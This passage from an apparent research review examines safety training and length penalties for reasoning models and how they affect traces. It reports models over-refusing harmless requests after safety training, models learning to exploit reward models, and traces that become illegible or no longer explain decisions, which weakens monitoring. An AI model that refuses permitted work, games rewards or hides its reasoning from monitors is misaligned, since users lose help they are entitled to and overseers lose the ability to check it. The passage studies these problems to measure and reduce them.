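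The first experiment trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would refuse from its internal activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. The probe's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe given only the first token's text did little better than guessing on most models, so the prediction didn't depend on the opening word.

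A reasoning trace may still be useful even when the model's decision can be predicted early. Some requests are so clearly harmful that the model will refuse them whatever it writes in the trace, and Ri and colleagues accept that deciding these early is not a fault. They also cite work showing that early activations predict answers to easy reasoning problems better than answers to hard ones. Many refusals may likewise be predictable early because they are easy decisions.

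The second experiment cut traces short, as in the truncation test, but sampled several answers from each cut. The researchers generated eight traces per request, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each, and sampled eight answers each time. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, the variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when half are refusals. One refusal in eight gives 0.44. If a coin toss decided each answer, the average would be 0.875. All four models averaged below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in the direction set at the start.

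But the formula compares answers given after the same fraction of the trace, so it would not detect a model that always answered after 20% of its trace and always refused at the end. The first 20% could also contain the rule check that determined whether the model answered or refused.

Turning reasoning off changed the majority answer for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning therefore affects some decisions, but it didn't improve them overall. It made three models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B less likely to answer either.

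In the third experiment, three language models labelled every sentence in four reasoning traces for each of 500 requests as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards an answer, or neutral. A swing is a change from one side to the other. For example, a model might write that killing a Python process sounds violent, then that the user only wants to stop a program. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it.

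Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a swing did have an effect, the share of refusals nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested.

| Model | Swings per trace | Swings with an effect, per trace | Share with an effect |
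|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

The true share of swings that matter may be somewhat higher. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a wrong label can create a false swing. With 100 answers on each side, the test would usually miss a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. A swing can also be a real check without changing the answer, as when a model reconsiders a sound decision and keeps it.

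Ri and colleagues note that they tested only open models of moderate size, and much larger ones may behave differently. They also studied only the choice between answering and refusing, not factual accuracy, deception, privacy or longer conversations.

### What six training methods changed

Ri and colleagues then trained all four models with six safety methods: ThinkSafe, STAR-1, R1-ACT, SafeKey, STAIR and RAPO. R1-ACT adds a harm assessment to the trace. SafeKey extends STAR-1 with extra training on the sentence where a trace turns towards a safe answer. STAIR searches the model's own responses for better and worse ones and trains on the pairs with DPO. RAPO rewards safety analysis that suits the request.

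Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, then the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Source of traces | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9, 6.0 | 47.3, 38.5 | 26.5, 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | Outside | 41.0, 45.5 | 35.8, 45.3 | 71.7, 14.8 |
| SafeKey | Outside | 56.3, 28.0 | 52.7, 33.5 | 71.0, 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | Outside | 57.0, 37.8 | 53.5, 39.2 | 54.6, 46.7 |
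| ThinkSafe | The model itself | 30.9, 44.6 | 40.8, 40.8 | 18.8, 52.3 |
| STAIR | The model itself | 53.8, 45.3 | 47.5, 38.8 | 26.4, 68.6 |
| RAPO | The model itself | 34.7, 35.0 | 55.4, 53.4 | 44.0, 67.5 |

No method improved both figures on any model. Over-refusal rose in 21 of the 24 combinations, including all six for Olmo, where it went from 21.2% to between 27.7% and 49.9%. ThinkSafe raised it from 6.0% to 44.6% on Qwen3-8B, far more than the rise from 0.8% to 2.8% that its developers reported for Qwen3-4B. The different models and test prompts may explain part of the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, which already had safety training, became much less safe after STAR-1 and SafeKey, perhaps because imitating outside reasoning traces overwrote what it had learned.

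When a model refuses a harmless request, it may have applied an irrelevant safety rule in its reasoning. Over-refusal is only an indirect sign of this, because a model can refuse without mentioning any rule. It can also write out an irrelevant rule check and then answer helpfully, so counting refusals would not detect that check.

Ri and colleagues also measured how the training affected swings. They excluded R1-ACT because it had improved safety so little. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, left the first-token probe about as accurate as before and made swings rarer, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 and also made swings rarer, but mostly preserved the number of swings that affected the answer.

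Ri and colleagues count both results as failures to increase deliberation. The result for outside traces could also be a modest gain in relevance, because a larger share of the remaining swings affected the answer. But the numbers are small, since the untrained models averaged fewer than one such swing per five traces.

Adding safety text without training had a similar drawback. A five-word safety reminder at the start of Olmo's traces cut harmful answers from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. Swings that affected the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace.

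#### Detailed rules or example cases

The wording of the rules may be part of the problem. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared long, detailed safety rules with a short principle and a few example cases. Putting the long rules in the prompt made all three tested models less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the rules draw the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

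They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests with three kinds of response: a plain refusal, reasoning from detailed rules, or reasoning from the short principle and cases. Models trained to reason from the principle and cases were safer and more helpful than those trained to reason from detailed rules. Training on plain refusals made the models much less helpful, but it protected them best in three of four jailbreak comparisons. Compared with plain refusals, reasoning therefore did more to preserve helpfulness than to improve safety.

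Jin and colleagues then developed CADA, which applies reinforcement learning to the model's own case-based reasoning. They report less over-refusal and little change on general benchmarks. Their scores exclude the reasoning trace, so the better results with cases don't show that the models wrote fewer irrelevant steps.

### The case for proportionate safety reasoning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that models need more safety reasoning when a harmful request is complicated. They split Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces into sentences and counted the tokens in the sentences about safety. The table covers harmful requests at three levels of complexity.

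| Request | Average trace, tokens | Safety share when the model answered | Safety share when it refused | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| Indirect | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| Complex | 1,096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

Refusals came with a larger share of safety text at every level, but this doesn't show that the text caused them. A model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety and less about the task than one that is going to answer. Ri and colleagues' probe makes this explanation plausible. The share of safety text also falls partly because the traces get longer. If refusals had traces of average length, they contained about 200 tokens of safety text for explicit requests and 270 for complex ones.

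Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for longer analysis of complicated harmful requests. In their simplified model, a prompt mixes one harmful goal with *k* harmless ideas, and the number of safety steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*. This result doesn't establish how much analysis a harmless request needs.

RAPO first trains the model to open every trace with a separate safety paragraph, even for harmless requests. Reinforcement learning then adds two rewards. One is +1 or −1 for the answer, depending on whether the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. The other scores the safety paragraph:

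| Safety paragraph | Reward |
|---|---|
| Suits the complexity of the request | +1 |
| Too superficial | 0 |
| Longer or more complicated than needed | 0 |
| Missing or incoherent | −1 |

This scoring discourages excessive analysis, but it also penalizes a model for going straight to the task.

On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, RAPO cut the share that Qwen3-8B answered from 62.3% to 7.4%. It also moderately reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 99.2% to 90.4%, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 63.0% to 60.3%.

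Testing the two rewards separately casts doubt on how much the safety paragraph contributes. For Qwen3-1.7B, the initial imitation stage cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.9% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 34.4% with only the safety-paragraph reward, 22.3% with only the answer reward, and 15.8% with both. Rewarding proportionate analysis seems to help mainly when the model is also rewarded for acting on it.

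Ri and colleagues also found that RAPO made Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B worse at handling both harmful and harmless requests, although they had to adapt the method to those models' formats.

### Evidence that reasoning goes deeper than refusal habits

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that ordinary chat models refuse by habit. They disabled the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most useful for telling true answers from false ones. Probes could then no longer make that distinction, but they still separated safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly. However, the probes for true and false answers were only a little over 60% accurate before the heads were disabled, so the experiment mainly shows that recognizing harm is much easier than recognizing a correct answer.

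Their training results are stronger evidence. On average, 26.0% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Llama 2 7B after ordinary safety fine-tuning, compared with 7.6% after fine-tuning with safety reasoning. The average score on general tasks was about the same (43.8% and 44.1%).

Even then, the reasoning and the answer didn't always match. In about 15% of failures, the model either reasoned correctly and gave an unsafe answer or reasoned badly and gave a safe one. Alignment-Weighted DPO is Hu and colleagues' attempt to fix this. A judge scores the harmfulness of the trace and the answer separately for each response in a preference pair. If the two traces differ by *d*<sub>trace</sub> and the two answers by *d*<sub>answer</sub>, the trace gets the weight

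$$w_{\text{trace}}=\frac{d_{\text{trace}}}{d_{\text{trace}}+d_{\text{answer}}}$$

and the answer gets the rest. With differences of 3 and 1, three-quarters of the training signal goes to the trace. Hu and colleagues report that this improves safety without a significant loss of general ability. The judge scores only harm, so a harmless but irrelevant step would go uncorrected.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found more direct evidence that traces affect decisions. For 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, they sampled five traces per request and five answers per trace. In all four models tested, answers to the same request varied much less when they came from the same trace than when they came from different traces, so some decisions were not yet fixed when the trace began.

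Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined the 32 requests per model for which the trace mattered most, so these findings are weak evidence about typical requests. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often settled the outcome in the first sentence of its trace. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, settled it gradually. GPT-OSS-20B also had the highest share of effective swings in Ri and colleagues' study. Both results suggest that deliberative alignment can make safety steps matter more, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the results to the method alone.

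Training a model on another model's safety reasoning may not transfer this benefit. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six chat models on safety reasoning traces from seven reasoning models. The chat models learned to write safety reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, often to requests they answered safely on most other attempts. The choice of reasoning model also affected general ability. Training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut a 14-billion-parameter chat model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about half. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show which reasoning steps were missing or wrong.

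### Safety checks on ordinary prompts

None of these studies counted how often rule-checking text appears in traces for ordinary mathematics, programming or advice, so they don't show whether safety training makes models write irrelevant checks on such prompts. Wei and colleagues counted safety text only for harmful requests, and Ri and colleagues took all their harmless requests from over-refusal tests.

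There is good reason to check whether RAPO leads models to include unnecessary safety reasoning on harmless prompts. At the end of RAPO's training of Qwen3-8B, the judge found no reasoning trace with a missing or incoherent safety paragraph, although half the training prompts were harmless. RAPO's highest complexity level also includes code completion and multi-step tasks, so a difficult programming question could require a longer safety analysis than a simple one.

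A judge prompt in *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) could help measure this. The judge marks which of three safety policies a trace explicitly reasons about. An evaluator could apply it to traces for the same ordinary prompts before and after safety training, and add a question about general remarks such as "this request is harmless". People should check a sample of the advice prompts, because a safety step that is irrelevant to Mia's problem may be essential in a question about medicine doses.

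The evaluator should report both the share of traces that contain a safety check and how many tokens the check uses. A 20-token check is a quarter of an 80-token trace, but only 0.3% of a 6,000-token solution to a competition problem.

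## Training for shorter reasoning

Preference training shortened Nemotron-Cascade's traces as a side effect. Developers also shorten traces deliberately, because reasoning tokens cost money and users have to wait for them. A length penalty can be part of the same training stage as preference rewards, so someone comparing checkpoints could conclude that alignment training removed steps when the penalty did.

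Training for shorter reasoning is meant to reduce *overthinking*, where a model keeps writing after more steps have stopped helping, but it can cause *underthinking*, where the model stops before doing enough work to solve the problem.

### How a length penalty enters the reward

The simplest penalty takes a small amount per token off the reward for a correct answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the formula as

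$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where *L* is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty per token. A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly.

Suppose γ is 0.001 and the model writes two traces for Mia's problem. Trace A has all three steps and then repeats the final subtraction as a check. Trace B has only the three steps.

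| Trace | Before | After a cut | What the cut removes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 tokens, reward 0.88 | 80 tokens, reward 0.92 | The repeated check | £2 both times |
| B | 80 tokens, reward 0.92 | 60 tokens, reward 0.94 | The cost of the four packs | £2 both times |

The formula rewards both cuts because it counts tokens without assessing their content. A coverage score would stay at 4 for trace A but fall to about 3 for trace B.

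The pressure to shorten reasoning is strongest on easy problems. If a GRPO group contains three correct attempts of 120, 80 and 60 tokens, the average reward is 0.913. The longest attempt is below average, so training makes it less probable. Adding a fourth, wrong attempt would lower the average to 0.685, and training would then make all three correct attempts more probable. Vollmer (2026) proved in *Think Twice* that another length reward similarly began to penalize long correct solutions once more than two-thirds of a group's answers were right. A one-line limit on the reward fixed this.

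Easy problems need long traces least, but they are also where a missing step is least likely to show up in accuracy.

Several methods from 2026 adjust the length penalty to the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeed, so the model can reason at greater length on hard problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares shorter and longer attempts at each question. It penalizes length when the shorter attempts are more accurate and rewards length when the longer ones are.

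*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each reasoning step by its information gain towards the correct answer, and shifts the length penalty towards steps that add nothing. This should protect steps that the model needs, but it gives less protection to steps that the model can do internally and a reader still needs to see.

### Lost reasoning in GPT-OSS-120B

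Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how a length penalty affected the content of traces as well as accuracy. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on GPQA science questions, with eight attempts per question. The penalty applied only when all eight attempts were correct. It was zero up to the group's median length, then rose to 1 for the longest attempt, cancelling its whole reward.

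A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, using the rubric of Emmons and colleagues. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two:

$$M=\sqrt{\text{coverage}\times\text{legibility}}$$

A trace rated 1 for coverage and 4 for legibility gets a combined score of 2, while an ordinary average would give it 2.5. A zero on either rating makes the combined score zero, so legible prose can't make up for missing reasoning.

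The table shows the original model, the model after 200 steps of compression, and the compressed model after a repair described below.

| Measure | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace, tokens | 881 → 261 → 384 | 258 → 89 → 119 | 2,646 → 1,255 → 1,637 |
| Coverage | 3.670 → 3.235 → 3.448 | 3.927 → 3.793 → 3.847 | 3.783 → 3.413 → 3.500 |
| Combined score | 3.794 → 3.480 → 3.657 | 3.958 → 3.872 → 3.908 | 3.869 → 3.628 → 3.685 |
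| Accuracy, % | 50.4 → 44.3 → 46.6 | 78.6 → 75.5 → 76.7 | 77.9 → 58.8 → 64.2 |

Compression lowered the combined score by 0.314 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.241 on AIME and 0.086 on MMLU-Pro. Coverage fell further than the combined score on all three benchmarks, so most of the loss came from missing reasoning rather than unclear writing.

The 19-point fall on AIME is large, although Anwar and colleagues call the effect on accuracy slight. With four attempts at each of 60 problems, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The penalty applied only to questions the model got right all eight times. The habit of short reasoning, learned on questions the model found easy, seems to have carried over to much harder ones.

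The accuracy loss also makes the coverage scores harder to interpret. The averages include every sampled trace, and the compressed model failed more often, so some low scores may come from incoherent attempts at problems it could no longer solve. Scoring only the problems both versions solved would show whether successful traces also leave out steps.

Two of the published traces show the difference. One question is to identify which of ten statements about neural networks is true. Both models pick the right one, but the compressed model writes that many are false, while the repaired model goes through the others in turn. In an AIME problem about counting the solutions of an equation, the compressed model fails to exclude the endpoints of the interval in one case and answers 150. The repaired model works through that case and correctly answers 149.

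### Rewarding informative traces

The repair rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs. The reward for a trace and its output is

$$r=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{average}}}$$

where *T* is the output's length in tokens and $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability the model gives that output after its own trace. To get $p_{\text{average}}$, the researchers average the probability of the same output over all the traces for the question, including its own. This is an estimate of the *mutual information* between trace and output, meaning how much one tells you about the other once the question is known.

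Suppose an output is the single token "£2", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the trace that produced it and 0.3 after the only other trace. The average is 0.6, so the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If the output were equally probable after both traces, the reward would be 0.

As safeguards, Anwar and colleagues capped the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training would concentrate on the rest, and limited how much the outputs following a given trace could change, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. The repair used no correctness reward and no feedback from the judge.

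After 500 steps, it had recovered 56.3% of the average loss in the combined score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, it recovered 42.4% of the loss and kept 82.2% of the savings, and on AIME, it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Scoring with two other judge models, from Anthropic and Google, gave almost the same improvement on GPQA-Diamond.

A trace that states the answer would also carry information about the output. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of traces containing a copy of the final response rose from 2% to 15%, but deleting these copies before scoring made almost no difference, so copying doesn't explain the gain.

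#### The length control

Longer traces have more room for missing steps, so the researchers also trained the compressed model with a reward of 0.01 for every token in the trace, on top of the reward for correct answers. This scored higher than the repair on all three benchmarks, but with longer traces. On GPQA-Diamond it reached 3.702 with an average of 754 tokens, compared with 3.657 and 515 tokens for the repair. Applying the paper's formulas to the other two benchmarks gives:

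| Benchmark | Repair: loss recovered, savings kept | Length reward: loss recovered, savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 42%, 82% | 72%, 46% |
| AIME | 24%, 72% | 70%, 44% |

On MMLU-Pro, the repair recovered 42% of the loss and gave up 18% of the savings from compression, which is a good trade. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the loss and gave up 28% of the savings, which is no better than partly undoing the compression.

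A fairer test compares traces of similar length. Among GPQA-Diamond traces of 202 to 442 tokens, the repaired model scored 3.50 and the compressed one 3.40, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.18 across all traces. The repair seems to improve the content of the traces as well as increase their length, but for this kind of damage, letting the model write more gives most of the same benefit.

### Length-regularized DPO in Ling

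Some variants of DPO that correct for length did well on chat benchmarks. However, in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes two chat models, the Ling Team at Ant Group reports that adding a length term to DPO shortened responses but performed worse than ordinary DPO, particularly on mathematics and code.

The team suspects that hard problems in these subjects need longer solutions, which the length term discouraged the model from learning. This is plausible, since a chat model that reasons inside its reply can't shorten the reply without shortening the reasoning. But the team gives no figures and did not examine the reasoning steps, so the report can't show whether the shorter solutions were incomplete.

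### Shortening under an accuracy constraint

Another approach is to shorten traces only while accuracy holds up. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's accuracy with that of a frozen copy of the original model on every batch of training problems. If the model is less accurate by more than a set tolerance, the next update rewards only correct answers. Otherwise, the update rewards only shorter responses. Once the responses stop shrinking, a second stage improves accuracy while holding length roughly constant.

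They tested this method on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and compared it with others, including ThinkPrune, which cuts off every training response at a fixed limit (here 1,000 tokens), and ShorterBetter, which trains the model towards the shortest correct response.

| Training | GSM8K: accuracy, % | GSM8K: tokens | MATH500: accuracy, % | MATH500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 1,869 | 85.2 | 4,987 |
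| ShorterBetter | 71.2 | 294 | 82.5 | 3,205 |
| ThinkPrune | 81.5 | 1,128 | 85.7 | 4,206 |
| Constraint-rectified | 84.6 | 1,172 | 86.1 | 3,826 |

ThinkPrune and constraint-rectified training produced GSM8K responses of about the same length, but only ThinkPrune lowered accuracy. The averages don't show that both methods raised accuracy on some problems and lowered it on others. Among the GSM8K problems whose responses got shorter, accuracy fell on 34% and rose on 20% with ThinkPrune, compared with 20% and 24% with constraint-rectified training. Some of these changes are noise, because a model's success rate on a problem varies between runs.

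The constraint doesn't guarantee accuracy on new problems. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, responses became 45% shorter, but average test accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.0%. The training compares averages over a batch, so gains on some problems can offset losses on others, and the constraint doesn't apply to problems outside the training data.

The researchers also measured redundancy by compressing each response with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio of compressed size to original size means less repetition. The ratio rose from 0.356 to 0.423 with constraint-rectified training and to 0.388 with ThinkPrune. Short texts generally compress less well than long ones, so the fairest comparison is between these two methods, whose responses were similar in length. That comparison suggests that constraint-rectified training removed more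 repetition, though the ratio doesn't show whether any steps are missing.

### When shorter traces are as good or better

Long traces often contain a lot of unnecessary text. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Like CoTJudger's redundancy ratio, this figure overstates how much text is unnecessary, because it includes checks that confirmed the answer.

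The PUMA method tries to find a safe stopping point while the reasoning model is writing. A small embedding model flags a step that closely resembles the one before it. PUMA then asks the reasoning model for a trial answer, and normally stops the trace only if the model's confidence in that answer is high and the answer stays the same at the next flagged step. Across the five models and five benchmarks, this removed 26.2% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy.

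The average favors PUMA because it gives the two AIME tests, with 30 problems each, the same weight as the larger sets. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems, but fell from 57.6% to 55.6% on the much larger OlympiadBench.

Min and colleagues also had a model judge rate the traces themselves from 10 to 100. Completeness fell slightly, from 67.6 to 64.8, while coherence rose from 41.5 to 57.5 and conciseness from 15.7 to 40.2. This is direct evidence that much of a trace can be removed with little loss of necessary reasoning.

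PUMA doesn't change the model's weights, but its stopping points can supply training examples. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate traces cut at those points and, in a separate run for comparison, traces cut at candidate points spaced at fixed intervals. Average accuracy on three tests was 63.0% before training, 66.9% with PUMA's cuts and 54.1% with the fixed-interval cuts. The fixed-interval cuts saved more tokens (28% against 19%), but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of nearly 13 points, which suggests that the position of the cut matters a great deal.

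Reinforcement learning with PUMA's stopping points did slightly better, with 67.0% accuracy and 35% fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO without the stopping points reached 65.8%, so most of that gain came from the extra training rather than brevity. The evaluation of all the trained versions covered accuracy and length, but not the reasoning steps themselves.

#### Effects on what a trace explains

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shorter traces still explain a model's decisions. The researchers trained three models with ThinkPrune, with a target length in the prompt, or with a penalty based on the other attempts in the group. Other models then tried to predict each trained model's answer to a related question, first without its trace and then with it.

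The traces became less useful for prediction in 11 of 15 settings. In most of those, more than half of the loss occurred because the trained model answered less consistently, which no change to the traces could have fixed. One Olmo 3 model originally based its diabetes predictions on a patient's glucose level, and its traces stated this. After training, its traces still listed glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably depended on it.

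This drawback did not appear in other settings. The group-based penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and made them slightly more useful for prediction. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues in the prompts, the shorter traces mostly still revealed the cues' influence, except under very heavy compression. A model can disclose that it followed a hint in one sentence, so a shorter trace can keep the disclosure while losing steps from a long derivation. The study did not score completeness.

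Shortening reasoning can also affect safety. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested safety-trained models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning limits from 512 to 3,600 tokens. The models responded safely to jailbreaks more often when they had more tokens. The test used only 60 prompts and scored the responses, not the reasoning.

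### Telling useful shortening from harmful shortening

Shortening a model's reasoning is useful when it reduces redundancy without changing completeness. An evaluator needs to score redundancy and completeness on problems that the model solves both before and after training, and to test whether the model has become worse elsewhere.

| Test | Useful shortening | Harmful shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both checkpoints' traces for the same problem | The missing text is mostly repeats, asides and failed routes | The missing text includes steps that later steps depend on |
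| Delete the same kinds of step from the earlier model's traces and have it finish | It still gets the right answer | It makes more mistakes |
| Test harder problems from outside the training data | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls, even if easy problems are unaffected |
| Ask each question several times | Answers are as consistent as before | Answers vary more |
| Let the shortened model write more | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy recovers |

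Removing a single check from one trace will rarely change the answer, so an evaluator using the deletion test has to remove checks across many hard problems to see how often they would have caught a mistake.

In the GPT-OSS-120B experiment, the average combined score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 0.31, but the lowest score among four traces for each question fell by 0.50. The larger drop matters because a user normally sees only one trace and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

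Whether cutting a step does harm also depends on the reader, as with the gap in the pens trace. A teacher checking the method or an evaluator tracing an error may need a step that someone who only wants the answer does not. Evaluators should therefore decide who a trace is for before setting the standard for completeness.

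## Rewards that judge the reasoning itself

Some rewards judge the content of a reasoning trace, unlike a length penalty. Developers may use them deliberately to improve reasoning, or accidentally by giving the trace to a reward model meant to score only the answer. These rewards can improve the reasoning steps, but a model may also learn to write traces that earn the reward without explaining its answers.

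### Rewarding correct steps

*Process supervision* rewards the individual steps of a trace, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. People, or a reward model trained on their labels, mark each step as right or wrong, and the training procedure combines the marks into one reward.

How it combines them affects which traces the model learns to write. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to every true step in the traces for Mia's problem.

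| Reward | Full | Gap | Repeat | Aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the points | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of the points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest point of any step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the points penalizes the gap but rewards repeats and asides. Averaging the points or taking the lowest removes that incentive, but gives all four traces the same reward. Rewarding correct steps therefore doesn't automatically favour complete or relevant ones. To catch the gap, the reward model would also have to score coherence.

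Process supervision can still reduce reasoning errors that final-answer accuracy doesn't show. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, found that rewarding only answers gave about the same final accuracy as rewarding steps. But to get correct steps, they needed either step labels or a reward model that imitated such labels. Among solutions with the right answer, they cut the share with a reasoning error to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. This error rate directly measures the steps' correctness, but not their completeness.

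DeepSeek-AI decided against process supervision for R1's reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, whether those reward models score steps or answers. Retraining the reward model as new exploits appeared would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline.

R1's safety reward model evaluated the reasoning trace, but it was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Those labels concern harm, so the model does not reward a trace for including necessary steps or leaving out irrelevant ones.

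### The language-consistency reward

The reward that kept R1's traces in one language is much simpler:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A 200-word trace with 180 English words gets a score of 0.9 when the target language is English. The developers added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

GRPO can give this seemingly small bonus a strong effect. In DeepSeek-AI's version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are correct, and their language scores are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The average score is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the language scores were equal and two of the four answers were wrong. On problems the model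 always solves, the language of the trace can therefore determine the whole update.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Without it, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and performance on code was slightly worse. The developers kept the reward despite this drop because people find the resulting traces easier to read. They measured language consistency and accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traces also lost or gained steps.

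### Illegible traces

Reasoning training doesn't necessarily keep traces readable, because a reward for the answer doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow the trace. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Many wrote partly unreadable traces followed by perfectly readable answers, and the traces were less legible on harder questions.

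Jose also tested whether the unreadable text was useful. When the models had to continue from only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility didn't predict accuracy. A reasonable interpretation is that the unreadable passages contained useful reasoning that the models could have done just as well in plain language.

Some of the illegibility may come from how the hosting provider runs the model rather than from its training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of R1 on GPQA science questions with the same code but a different hosting provider. In this test, higher scores mean less legible traces.

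| | Jose's result | Repeat with another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Very illegible traces | 29.4% scored above 7 | None scored above 5 |

Both providers seem to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The repeat weakens the evidence from R1, but it doesn't explain R1-Zero's mixed languages, which DeepSeek-AI observed in its own training. The difference between providers is another reason to compare both checkpoints on the same server.

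OpenAI's o3 is a more extreme case. A forum discussion, *The unintelligibility is ours*, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from one of its traces. One participant compares such text to personal notes, which make sense to the person who wrote them. Another thinks it is language drift, where the wording gradually changes because nothing rewards the model for writing like a person, and points out that an efficient shorthand wouldn't repeat a word. The repetition is a good argument against the text being an efficient shorthand, but one phrase can't show whether o3 was using the words to solve the problem.

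Legibility also depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that researchers should judge traces partly by how well weaker models can use them. This matters because developers often use a cheaper model to monitor a stronger one, or train a small model on a large one's traces.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

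A reward on the trace could be harmless in one training run and damaging in another. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) offer a framework for predicting which. They divide the total reward into a part for the answer and a part for the trace, and ask how the two interact:

- The parts are *aligned* if writing out the reasoning that leads to a good answer also raises the trace reward.
- They are *orthogonal* if the trace reward has nothing to do with that reasoning.
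- They are *in conflict* if writing out that reasoning lowers the trace reward.

A simple version of their coin-flip task shows the difference. A coin starts heads up. Anna flips it, Ben leaves it alone and Cara flips it. To find which side is up, a model can write the state after each person's turn: tails, tails, heads. The model earns the answer reward for answering "heads".

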